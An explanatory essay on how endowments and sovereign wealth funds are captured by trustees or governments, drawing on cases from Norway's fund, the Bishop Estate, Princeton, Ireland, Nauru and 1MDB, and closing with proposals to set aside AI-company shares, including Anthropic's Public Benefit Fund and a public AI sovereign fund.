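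The Graver committee had already considered something close to Stoltenberg's paradox. In 2003, critics argued that Norway could not consistently refuse to invest in weapons that its own forces used. The committee answered that buying a weapon serves the country's defense, while buying shares in its manufacturer serves only to make a profit. A person can therefore support Norway's NATO membership and still think the fund should not earn money from nuclear warheads.

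Graver's point about shares also weakens the security argument. If the fund buys Lockheed Martin shares from another investor, Lockheed receives nothing and builds no additional missiles, so NATO's deterrent is no stronger. The critics' argument has the same weakness, because excluding Lockheed removes no warheads. The dispute is therefore about whether Norway should profit from these weapons, and the new exception makes the answer depend on who owns them. A component made in an American factory would be acceptable even if the same component from a Chinese factory were not, although both countries are nuclear powers under the treaty.

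Other critics worried about the Council's smaller role. Tollersrud cites the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu, who thinks weakening the Council will encourage Norwegian and foreign interests to put more pressure on the authorities. This is plausible, since a minister can no longer point to published independent advice. But the Americans complained about Caterpillar under the old system, so published advice did not prevent foreign pressure. Sandbu also thinks Norway's reputation will suffer if it decides its ethics are too expensive when it is richer than ever.

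The committee's proposals are not yet rules, so in December 2026 the fund remains under the interim guidelines, and Norges Bank cannot add companies to the exclusion list. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said in October that the report would go out for consultation before the government made its own proposal. Labour has no majority and relies on the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budgets. Both parties oppose the nuclear exception, but Labour might find votes for it on the right, where the Conservatives called the report a good starting point.

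### A revised mandate or an abandoned principle

On one reading, Norway was entitled to change its own rules, as any democracy is. The Graver committee wanted elected politicians to approve the list of excluded products, and politicians had already changed the criteria in 2016 and 2021. When they suspended the system, they appointed a committee, published its mandate and promised a public consultation. As the fund's founder, the Norwegian state can still revise its terms, whereas Francis Jackson and Stephen Girard were dead when courts had to reinterpret theirs.

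Protecting returns also serves an ethical purpose. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), parliament unanimously affirmed in 2021 that the fund has two equally important ethical objectives, one of which is to preserve the money for later generations. A Council that could exclude a tenth of the fund without weighing the cost to those generations would have neglected that duty.

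The less flattering reading is that Norway kept to its principles while doing so cost the fund little. Companies tied to conflicts in Myanmar, Sudan, Ukraine and the West Bank accounted for almost a quarter of the bank's decisions to exclude companies or put them under observation between 2015 and 2025. Parliament stopped the system only when Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon might be next. In his October speech, Stoltenberg argued that the line between civilian and military technology had blurred, which makes complicity harder to judge. But his main argument for acting at once was that exclusions could damage the fund, and that damage would be the same whether or not the companies were complicit.

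The nuclear exception is easier to defend as a change of mind. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave Norwegians a new reason to value their allies' weapons, and a person could reach Gjedrem's conclusion without thinking about returns. But Norway was already in NATO in 2003, and the principle had also become more expensive to follow, since a rule that Graver's committee expected to affect very few companies had come to exclude some of the West's largest defense manufacturers.

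The suspension seems to fit the second reading better, mainly because of its timing. Parliament could have ordered a review while the Council finished the cases it had already started. Instead, it stopped the Council from recommending exclusions, and the ministry then made its findings secret. This was still a retreat, even though the procedure was lawful.

The old rules made such a clash likely because they set no limit on how much of the fund the bank could exclude. Parliament might have avoided it by deciding in 2004 how much return it would give up for the second duty. But a cap on exclusions would favor the largest companies, because the bigger a company grew, the safer it would be from exclusion, however it behaved.

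## Capture by trustees and by governments

Some funds have lost money to the people who ran them or to governments with authority over them. A trustee can overpay himself, and a board can spend a gift on something the founder never wanted. A government can do more, because it makes the laws that bind a fund and often chooses the officials who enforce them. Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules of the country's sovereign wealth fund in 2025, though the money stayed in the fund.

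### Who can sue a charity's trustees

The directors of an American charity owe it duties of care, loyalty and obedience (Carlson and Calder, *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, 2018). They must inform themselves before they decide, put the charity's interests before their own, and keep to the law and the charity's stated mission. A director does not breach these duties just because a sensible investment loses money. Under a model law that most states have adopted in some version, she may even sell her own building to the charity if she discloses her interest, the terms are fair and a majority of the directors with no stake in the deal approve it.

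These duties matter only if somebody can enforce them. A charity usually has no named beneficiaries who could sue, so in most states the job falls to the attorney general, and often to nobody else.

The arrangement came from England, where the Court of Chancery began enforcing charitable trusts in the 15th century and the attorney general gradually became their main guardian. After independence, American courts at first refused to enforce such trusts unless a statute required it. The Supreme Court settled the matter in 1844, in a case about the will of Stephen Girard, the founder of the Philadelphia school. The Uniform Trust Code now lets founders sue as well, as Brody explains, but only while they are alive.

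The public therefore depends on what a Delaware court called "the inclination and budget of a public official". Brody gives an example of weak inclination. In 1905, B. F. Ferguson left $1 million for the Art Institute of Chicago to commission statues and monuments in the city's parks and streets. In 1933, the museum obtained a ruling that a "monument" could be a building, which allowed it to spend the money on extending its own premises. A lawyer who later challenged the plan wrote that the museum's complaint, the attorney general's answer and the judge's decree had all come from the same typewriter. The court dismissed the case because his client, a taxpayer, had no right to sue. A later attorney general reviewed the matter, and the museum agreed to spend the accumulated income on statues.

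An attorney general can also have a conflict of interest. Donors who had paid for a professorship at the University of Georgia pointed out that the attorney general, who was supposed to police the university's board, was also the board's lawyer. The court answered that another government lawyer could step in, and refused to let the donors sue.

For *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016) surveyed state charity offices in 2013 and 2014 and counted about 355 regulators in 48 jurisdictions, including accountants and support staff. Thirty-one percent of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post for this work, and more than half had fewer than three. In *Charitable Oversight*, a group of state officials (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) report that state offices' resources have stayed largely the same while the number of charities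 has grown. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, approved more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 through 2023, or roughly 850 for each state regulator if there are still about 355. The IRS examines less than 1 percent of tax-exempt organizations a year.

Nobody knows how many trustees cheat, because an office with the equivalent of half a full-time employee will miss most of those who do. When officials do act, the consequences for individuals can be mild. Brody describes the bankruptcy of a Pennsylvania hospital group whose executives had spent endowments and restricted gifts on running costs. The attorney general obtained a $94 million settlement, mostly from insurance, and prosecuted three executives. A judge dismissed the charges against two. The chief executive pleaded guilty to a single count and served several months in a work-release program.

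### Hawaii's Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, the last descendant of King Kamehameha I, wrote her will in 1883, when the native Hawaiian population had fallen to about 44,000. She left most of her estate, including 375,569 acres of land, in trust to build and run the Kamehameha Schools. She asked the justices of the kingdom's supreme court to choose future trustees. A century later, the justices of the state supreme court were still choosing them, officially acting as private individuals.

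According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii*, annual pay for a Bishop Estate trustee rose from $50,000 to more than ten times that within a couple of decades. Each trustee eventually received more than $1 million a year, according to the same publication's *Bishop Estate to Pay IRS $9 Million but Retain Its Tax-Exempt Status*. The five trustees said they worked full time as the estate's executives and deserved executive salaries.

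High pay was only one of the complaints. The will required the trustees to spend the trust's income and publish a detailed account in a Honolulu newspaper every year. *Renewed Trust* (Brandt, King and colleagues, 1999) reported that the trustees had not published the account for many years. It also reported that they had added $351 million of income to the capital and hidden this from the court that supervised them. The group, which included a federal judge and a professor of trust law, had campaigned against the trustees and was not neutral. But the state's lawsuit made similar claims about pay and management and alleged more than $200 million in investment losses. One trustee, Henry Peters, maintained that the estate had never been more prosperous.

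The trustees overpaid themselves, but they also saved too much of the schools' money, including the hidden $351 million. A payout rule that limits spending would not have prevented this excess saving.

Brandt and colleagues say that successive judges, attorneys general and court-appointed reviewers also failed as watchdogs for years. In 1997, students, parents, teachers and alumni began to complain about how one trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, was running the schools. They had no legal right to sue, and when the board did not respond, they marched to the supreme court building. That August, Brandt and four others published the essay "Broken Trust" in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin, after the city's other newspaper had put them off for weeks. Three days later, the governor called for an investigation. The Los Angeles Times article *Trustees of Hawaii's Bishop Estate Come Under Increasing Fire* reported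 critics' complaint that the trustees were far too close to the judges who had appointed them.

The same justices would normally have heard the trustees' appeals. They promised to step aside only after a court-appointed reviewer, Colbert Matsumoto, issued a damning report. Another judge would not remove the trustees, even temporarily, without a full trial. The IRS, which did not answer to anyone in Hawaii, had more effect. It warned that the estate would lose its tax exemption unless all five trustees left permanently, and the estate's interim trustees estimated that losing the exemption would cost $750 million. On May 7, 1999, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999), Judge Kevin Chang temporarily removed four trustees and accepted the resignation of the fifth, Oswald Stender, who had sued to remove Lindsey. All five eventually resigned permanently.

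The former trustees kept most of what they had earned. Daysog (2000), in *$20.1 million Kamehameha tab to be paid by insurance*, reported that the estate's insurer would pay the whole settlement with the state and up to $4 million of the trustees' legal bills. The schools received $14.1 million. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001) reported that the IRS charged each former trustee about $40,000 in tax, or roughly two weeks' pay at $1 million a year. The estate owed $9 million in back taxes, plus interest. Many people in Hawaii believed that Margery Bronster, the attorney general who brought the case, lost her job because of it.

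The schools did well afterward. The IRS settlement required the estate to hire a chief executive and an independent auditor, and the interim trustees agreed to aim to spend about 4 percent of the endowment's value each year, excluding most of the undeveloped land. Kamehameha Schools' *Trustees Petition for Review of Trustee Selection Process and Trustee Terms* (2022) valued the endowment at $14.7 billion in June 2021.

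### Robertson v. Princeton

The Bishop trustees took money for themselves. The Robertson family accused Princeton of spending a gift on the university's priorities instead of the donor's.

In 1961, Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P grocery fortune, gave $35 million to create a foundation for the graduate program at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School. The program was to prepare students for careers in government, especially in international affairs. According to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008), federal tax law required the university to control this kind of foundation. Princeton therefore appointed four of the seven board members and the family appointed three. Marie's husband, Charles, chaired the board until shortly before his death in 1981.

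The board had its first disputed vote more than 40 years after the gift. The foundation's endowment had grown to about $500 million, and in 2002 the university's side wanted professionals to replace the three board members who managed it as volunteers. One of the three, the Robertsons' son William, strongly opposed giving the job to Princeton's own investment company. He also objected that the university had spent $22 million on two buildings without the board's approval. He and other relatives sued that July.

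Through the lawsuit, the Robertsons obtained almost half a million pages of Princeton's files. *Poisoned Ivy Fight at Princeton Escalates Over Use of a Family's Gift* (2006) describes a confidential 1972 memo in which the school's dean complained to Princeton's president about the family's insistence on federal service. The family eventually claimed that Princeton had misspent about $200 million. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the university had returned $782,375, less than half a percent of that sum. Princeton said it had not misspent this amount either, but had failed to tell the board that the money would support students in economics, politics and sociology.

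Princeton University (2006) argued that it had undercharged the foundation. For example, it said it had saved the foundation more than $13 million by paying the school's bills during the year and collecting the foundation's share only at the end, while the foundation's money kept earning returns. But Princeton had also told the court that its own funds, not the foundation's, paid for certain fellowships. Its accounts later showed otherwise, and it had to correct the statement.

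The two sides settled in December 2008, weeks before the trial. Ollwerther's *Robertson lawsuit settled* reports that the foundation closed and its remaining assets, which had been worth at least $700 million, went into a restricted fund that Princeton alone controls. Those assets also provided $40 million for the family's legal costs, $50 million plus interest for a new foundation to prepare students for government service, and about $25 million for Princeton's uninsured legal costs. These payments totaled about $115 million, more than three times the original gift, and over half of that was for legal costs.

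No judge decided who was right, and both sides called the outcome a success. The university's lawyer said that the settlement preserved the donor's intent. William Robertson said that officials had refused for decades to honor their commitment to his parents. The money did pay for education at Princeton, so this was not theft, but the university may have gradually come to treat the gift as its own, as Turgot predicted custodians would.

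The family could bring the case because it had three seats on the board and a private charitable foundation to pay its lawyers. That foundation shrank from about $50 million to less than $20 million during the lawsuit, and Princeton complained that paying the family's legal bills was an improper use of charitable money. A founder whose children had neither board seats nor $40 million for a lawsuit would have to rely on the attorney general to take up the case.

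### Governments that change the law

A court can order a trustee to repay what he took, but it can seldom help a fund when a government changes the law before taking the assets.

In medieval England, many people endowed chantries, which paid priests to say masses for their founders' souls. Some of the priests also taught local children. In 1545, when Henry VIII was paying for wars against France and Scotland, Parliament gave him the power to seize chantry property. He died before he could use it widely. In 1547, under his son Edward VI, Parliament abolished the chantries on the ground that masses for the dead were superstition. In the same act, it promised to put the property to better uses, such as grammar schools, the universities and the poor. Some schools survived or reopened with royal support, but the Crown sold much of the land and spent a good deal of the proceeds on war.

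No wording in the founders' deeds could have saved the perpetual masses they had asked for. The religious argument against the masses was probably sincere, since Protestants rejected the idea of purgatory. But the government also needed money, and the argument applied to property that was easy to sell.

Ireland's case is easier to defend. In 2001, it set up the National Pensions Reserve Fund to help pay for pensions as the population aged. The government was to put in 1 percent of national income every year, and the law barred withdrawals until 2025. After the country's banks collapsed, parliament passed a law in 2009 that let the finance minister direct the fund to invest in them. Over the next few years the fund put in about €20 billion, most of what it had. In 2014, the government turned what remained into a fund for investing in the Irish economy.

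An elected parliament voted openly for the change during an emergency, eight years after the 2025 date was set, and nobody stole anything. Without the fund, Ireland would have had to borrow even more when lenders were already demanding very high interest. The state later recovered much of the money by selling its bank shares. Still, people who expected to draw pensions after 2025 bore a risk that the original law was supposed to spare them.

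A government that taxes a fund takes less than one that seizes it, and leaves the fund's purpose unchanged. In 2017, Congress put a 1.4 percent tax on the investment income of private universities with large endowments. In July 2025, it raised the rate to 4 percent for universities with more than $750,000 of endowment per student and to 8 percent for those with more than $2 million, and exempted those with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students. A university with 4,000 students and a $10 billion endowment has $2.5 million per student, so it would pay the 8 percent rate. On $600 million of taxable investment income, its annual tax would rise from $8.4 million to $48 million. If it spends 5 percent of its endowment a year, the new tax would equal almost a tenth of that spending.

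Supporters of the tax can cite both Hansmann's doubts about universities' reasons for holding so much money and the tax breaks that helped the endowments grow. Opponents object that the highest rate affects only a handful of institutions, some of which were in open conflict with the president when the law passed. A tax on so few institutions can punish them even if its formula uses only endowment size and student numbers. Congress also raised the top rate from 1.4 to 8 percent in eight years, so a university planning for the next century cannot assume that 8 percent is the limit.

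### Mismanagement in Nauru and theft in Malaysia

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, became independent in 1968 and for a time was one of the richest countries in the world per person. It exported phosphate, which farmers use as fertilizer, from deposits that everyone knew would run out. The Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust invested part of the income for landowners and for the years after mining ended. It bought hotels and office buildings abroad, including a tower in Melbourne. It also backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks in 1993.

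Dishonesty may have caused some of the loss, but bad investments and overspending seem to explain much of it. Governments kept spending as phosphate income fell, and they borrowed against the trust's property. In 2004, creditors took over the trust's Australian buildings, and most of the savings were gone by the time islanders needed them.

The capture of the Malaysian fund 1MDB was plain theft. The government created the fund in 2009 to promote development, and it raised most of its money by borrowing. Prime Minister Najib Razak, who was also finance minister, chaired its board of advisers. The US Justice Department alleged that officials and their associates diverted more than $4.5 billion and spent some of it on a yacht, paintings and producing the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

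Journalists working from leaked documents exposed the 1MDB scheme in 2015. Najib replaced the attorney general, who had been investigating, and the new attorney general cleared him. The government also made the state auditor's report on the fund an official secret. Najib's coalition lost the 2018 election, its first defeat since independence, and prosecutors reopened the case. Najib went to prison in 2022 over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary.

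These distinctions matter to a founder because each danger calls for a different remedy. Auditors and prosecutors can act against theft, while mismanagement calls for better managers and limits on borrowing. Neither remedy would have protected Ireland's fund, whose managers did what the law required.

### What happens when politicians help to invest

Spectacular cases are poor evidence about ordinary funds. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) looked for a more general pattern in 2,662 deals that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007, such as takeovers and purchases of stakes in private companies. These funds held $3.1 trillion, about 60 percent of the world's sovereign wealth fund assets. The study recorded whether politicians took part in running each fund and whether the fund relied mainly on outside managers.

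Sovereign wealth funds that involved politicians made 45 percent of their deals in their own country, compared with 31 percent for other funds. Funds with outside managers made 8 percent of their deals at home. In an analysis that gave larger deals more weight and accounted for both features at once, a deal was about 41 percentage points more likely to be domestic if politicians were involved and 27 points less likely if outside managers were.

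Investing at home may make sense if politicians know of good local companies that foreign investors have missed. To test this, the study used the price-earnings ratio, which is a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share. A high ratio means investors are paying a lot for each dollar of profit. Many of the companies were private and had no share price, so it used the average ratio for listed companies in the same industry and country.

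Funds with politicians involved bought into more expensive industries, with price-to-earnings ratios about four points higher. Over the next year, the ratios in those industries fell by about 4 percent, while ratios in the industries chosen by outside managers rose by about 2 percent. Returns could be measured directly for the smaller group of deals in listed companies, and deals by funds with politicians involved did 16 percent worse over six months. This looks more like chasing fashionable industries or helping local firms than like inside knowledge.

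The study acknowledges that it does not prove that politicians caused the poor results. Its information on how each fund was run dates from 2008, although some of the deals were more than 20 years older. A fund set up to develop the local economy is supposed to invest at home, and may also be more likely to have ministers on its board. That could explain the domestic deals, but not why the funds bought at high prices. The study's percentages also imply that only seven of the 29 funds had politicians involved, four of them in Asia, so one or two unusual funds could have had a large effect on the results. The study found no significant difference when it compared later operating profits instead of share prices.

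A company's shares usually rise when a sovereign wealth fund announces an investment in it, but by less than when a comparable private investor does. *Taming Leviathan*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, found that this gap was wider when the fund invested in its own country. Shareholders apparently expect a government investor to bring some political trouble, particularly at home.

### What the Santiago Principles can and cannot do

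The Santiago Principles were meant to reassure people about this sort of interference. Governments receiving investments from sovereign wealth funds worried that the funds might serve their owners' foreign policy, and the funds worried about being shut out. The 24 principles cover a fund's legal basis and objectives, the division of work between its owner, governing body and managers, and its handling of investments and risk. Under the principles, managers should make individual decisions without political interference, and the fund should publish its policies and relevant financial information.

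Because the code is voluntary, members mostly assess themselves, and nobody can fine a fund or remove its managers for ignoring a principle. The wording also gives funds a lot of discretion over what they disclose. Bernstein and colleagues note that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the largest funds, published only its average returns over 20 and 30 years. A fund that earned 8 percent a year for 19 years and then lost 30 percent in the twentieth could truthfully report an average return of about 5.7 percent a year without revealing the recent loss.

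Outside researchers have tried to do better by scoring the funds. The economist Edwin Truman built one of the best-known scoreboards, which awards points for published rules and practices, such as a stated policy on withdrawals or an independent audit. Such scores are useful for comparing what funds disclose, and they give governments that want a better score a reason to disclose more. But a fund's documents show what its managers are supposed to do, which may differ from what they actually do. Princess Bishop's will, for example, required published accounts, so a scorer relying on it would have given her estate full marks on that point whether or not the trustees published them.

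A good score is also a poor guide to what a government will do in a crisis. Ireland belonged to the group that drafted the Santiago Principles, and its parliament redirected the pension fund only months later. Libya, then ruled by Muammar Gaddafi, also belonged to the group. When a high-scoring fund has done well, it is hard to tell whether its rules are the reason. Norway, for example, had honest courts and a free press before it had a fund.

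### Which protections held

A constitutional lock takes a decision away from ordinary majorities. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of its Permanent Fund since 1976. It also generally required a three-quarters vote to spend from a separate reserve, but legislators nearly emptied that reserve after 2014. This was not an abuse, because the reserve existed for hard times, but it shows that even a demanding vote requirement may not restrain a legislature that badly needs the money. Ireland's pension fund had weaker protection, because only an ordinary law restricted its use.

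Investing only abroad removes the temptation to rescue local companies. Norway learned this from experience in the 1970s and 1980s, before its fund existed. Bernstein and colleagues report that it spent oil income on subsidies for dying industries such as shipbuilding, and that much of the money for new ventures went to friends or relatives of politicians and officials. Norway's fund now invests only outside the country. Kiribati, another Pacific island state, began saving its mining income in 1956 and also invested it overseas. Mining ended in 1979, and decades later the fund's earnings still supplied about 30 percent of the government's revenue. But Nauru also put its savings abroad, where a government can still make poor investments, such as an office tower, and borrow against them.

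Publication helps if the accounts are honest and somebody reads them. Norway's fund publishes the name of every company it invests in, so Norwegians could argue about particular holdings during the war in Gaza. 1MDB also published accounts while its money was disappearing. Major international firms audited them, relying partly on documents that turned out to be false. At the Bishop Estate, the trustees ignored their duty to publish, and nobody made them comply.

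Dividing power among several bodies works only if they are independent of one another in practice. At the Bishop Estate, the division failed for years because the justices who chose the trustees also sat at the top of the courts that would judge them. It worked once the IRS, a determined attorney general and a different probate judge became involved, and the trustees lost their positions. In Malaysia, the prime minister could replace the attorney general, so the division was mainly nominal. Princeton's foundation had a divided board, but one side always had four of the seven votes.

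American proposals now try to make such funds more independent. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, and Omarova, in *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs*, argues that its institutional form could determine whether it succeeds. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Structuring a US Sovereign Wealth Fund* recommends a board whose members are confirmed by the Senate, serve staggered terms and can be removed only for misconduct or a similar cause. A president could then replace only a few members at a time. These rules would probably have slowed someone like Najib, but they would do less against a president whose party controls the Senate for a decade, or a Congress that rewrites the law.

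The last protection is a public that would notice the loss. Alaska's dividend gave voters a reason to defend the fund, though they may have been defending the dividend rather than the fund itself. The Kamehameha students and parents had a similar stake in their schools, and they did more to expose the trustees than years of official supervision had. Nauru's landowners also had a direct claim on their trust, but that did not protect the money. They had little reliable information about the investments, and for many years a comfortable income gave them little reason to ask.

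Almost all of this evidence comes from funds that survived or failed in public. Bernstein and colleagues took their facts about how funds were run from profiles published in 2008, four years after creditors seized Nauru's buildings, so their sample probably leaves out funds that had closed by then. Governance scoreboards also mostly rate funds that still exist. If a trustee quietly spent all of a small trust's money in 1950, there may be no lawsuit, newspaper story or score to record it. Norway's rules may be as good as they look, but other funds may have adopted similar rules and disappeared. A fair test would take every fund that adopted a given rule and count how many were still serving their purpose 50 years later.

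## Funds of AI company wealth with undecided uses

The newest funds with undecided uses have no track record yet, and several are only proposals. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that it would set aside 5 percent of its shares for the public good, but did not settle who would receive the money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already has a charity that owns part of the company. American politicians from both major parties have suggested that the federal government should own shares in AI companies.

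### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company's board may add another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). At that price, 5 percent of the company would be worth about $75 billion, nearly as much as the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in the offering. That was a record sum, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

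A fund that holds a single company's shares can gain or lose a lot quickly. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on the second day of trading, which would have added about $5 billion to the value of the 5 percent.

The size of any later additions depends on how Anthropic counts the increases. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the company reaches $3 trillion. If each 50 percent rise builds on the one before, the company has passed two steps, at $1.5 trillion and $2.25 trillion, and the fund could hold up to 9 percent of the shares. If each step is half of the original baseline, it has passed four, and the fund could hold up to 13 percent. The difference would be worth $120 billion. Either way, the board could decide to add nothing.

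Anthropic made the fund a limited liability company that it wholly owns, instead of a tax-exempt charity, so that the fund could switch between different kinds of giving. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations". Anthropic's main example of a problem the fund could address is the harm AI may do to workers.

An advantage of choosing an LLC is that it does not need a charitable purpose. The dispute over Charles Walker's will showed that making individuals richer is not in itself charitable. A charity could therefore help laid-off workers who were in need, but unlike an LLC, it probably could not send a check to everyone in a town because AI had put the main employer out of business.

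But while the LLC holds the shares, Anthropic owns the LLC and Anthropic's stockholders own Anthropic. The stockholders give up nothing until the fund gives something away, so a stockholder who cared only about money would want that never to happen.

It also isn't clear how the fund would turn its shares into cash. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who mentions selling shares or using dividends, if the company ever pays them. The 5 percent minimum payout for private foundations would come to about $3.75 billion a year, but it does not apply to an LLC.

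### Who would control the fund

In October, Anthropic promised to give details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Unless the fund has rules to the contrary, its owner decides what it does, so control of the fund depends on control of Anthropic.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders jointly control an LLC that holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Earlier that month, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed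 out that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

Directors whom the trust elects might protect the fund from people who want its money for something else. But they also have to run Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, so they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A charity's trustees have a simpler job because they have no duties to stockholders.

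Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, expects the real test to come when that benefit is costly. Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, gives directors some protection if they choose the public over profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he would run the company badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed more than the price. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors could probably defend giving away billions of dollars, but the law would not require them to.

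### Objections to Anthropic's plan

Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but found it too abstract to discuss. He warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who assumed business success had taught them how to give money away. He advised it to support nonprofits that already work well. But if Anthropic did only that, it would have little need for an LLC, because an ordinary charity can make those grants.

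Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of trying to win public favor "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". He is right about control, since Anthropic would own the fund. His complaint about disclosure may have been premature, because he made it on the day of the announcement. It will be stronger if the fund starts making grants before the public can read its rules.

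Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the fund could still serve the company's interests in less obvious ways. It could support research groups that favor the company's view of how governments should regulate AI, through grants that don't count as lobbying. It could also give nonprofits money to buy AI services from Anthropic. Some of these grants might do a great deal of good, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whom they were meant to help.

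EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported on October 26 that stockholders still had to approve the plan. It isn't clear whether they have since done so. If the vote comes after the public offering and follows the general rules, the founders' 50.1 percent could be enough to pass it.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large minority stake in the company and appoints its directors. The foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It has named health and protection against the dangers of AI as early priorities, but its mission would allow it to spend the money on almost any charitable purpose.

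Because the foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's 2025 reorganization. They allowed it to proceed on the conditions that the foundation keep its power over the company's board and that the directors put the mission ahead of stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. Neither official has comparable authority over Anthropic's fund, because it is not a charity.

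An attorney general could act if a director of the foundation took its money for himself, but would struggle to show that an honest grant fell outside a mission as broad as benefiting humanity. Even honest directors have a conflict of interest, because the foundation's wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares, and a safety measure that slows the company may also reduce what the foundation can give away.

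Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued, arguing that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust and broke the trust's terms by turning to profit-making. Very few donors could have afforded this lawsuit or the Robertson family's case against Princeton.

### The Windfall Clause

An earlier proposal would have given companies less choice. In 2020, researchers at Oxford suggested that AI companies adopt a "Windfall Clause", a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous compared with the world economy. The share would rise with the profits. A company would make the promise early, when it would cost little because the company was unlikely to have to pay. The same reasoning helped Alaskans agree to save their oil money before most of it had arrived.

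Like the clause, Anthropic's 2 percent steps could increase the public's share as the company grows. But the board can refuse each step, and by the time one is due, refusing it may be worth tens of billions of dollars to stockholders. The Windfall Trust, a newer nonprofit, has adopted the clause's aim of sharing AI's gains widely.

### Public funds

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much larger transfer on June 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require the leading AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a federally managed fund, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. The government would receive voting shares and board seats. Half of Anthropic alone would be worth about $750 billion at its offering price, roughly eight times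 the value of Alaska's Permanent Fund.

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products on the work of writers, artists and other creators, so the public should share in the proceeds. Schena notes that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported transferring half of the companies' stock to a public fund.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a smaller share. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that he wanted leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds. The British magazine Prospect names Anthropic, Meta and Google as the other companies he had in mind.

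The Trump administration has shown interest but has not adopted a plan. In June, the president said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support government ownership of AI stock. But by the end of July, according to Schena, officials had made little progress on the national sovereign wealth fund that Trump had ordered them to plan in 2025. Agencies had instead bought into individual companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel, in 30 deals worth $27 billion.

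Schena points out that the income from these stakes goes back to the government with no use decided in advance. If the government treated AI shares the same way, no existing rule would direct the money to people who lost their jobs to AI. The United States could end up with a very large public holding and no public fund by making more deals like those it already makes.

### Shareholder and regulator

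Prospect warns that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies. It suggests that Altman may see 5 percent as a small amount to give up for protection from regulation. If a new safety rule cut Anthropic's value by a tenth from $1.5 trillion, a government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $7.5 billion, and one with half of them would lose $75 billion.

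Governments already have this conflict because they collect more tax when companies are profitable, but owning shares would make it larger and easier to see. But Sanders also wants the votes and board seats so that the government can restrain dangerous uses of AI from the inside. One president could use the votes to tighten control, and the next could use them to help the companies grow faster.

The Hoover essay raises a different problem, which is that investors may put less money into the next AI company if the government takes half the equity of the current ones. Norway's oil was in the ground whatever the tax rate, but AI companies' value depends on people continuing to invest and invent. In theory, a one-time transfer should not discourage later investment, because investing less afterward would not avoid it. But investors would have to believe that Congress would never do it again,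 and a successful first transfer would give them a reason to doubt that. Altman's 5 percent would probably discourage investment much less.

### How far the money would go

American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect's figures. If AI eliminated 1 percent of those wages, replacing them would cost about $120 billion a year. A $75 billion fund that spent 5 percent of its value annually would cover about 3 percent of the loss. Spending the whole fund would replace the lost wages for seven or eight months. A fund that held half of Anthropic and spent 5 percent a year would cover a little less than a third of the loss.

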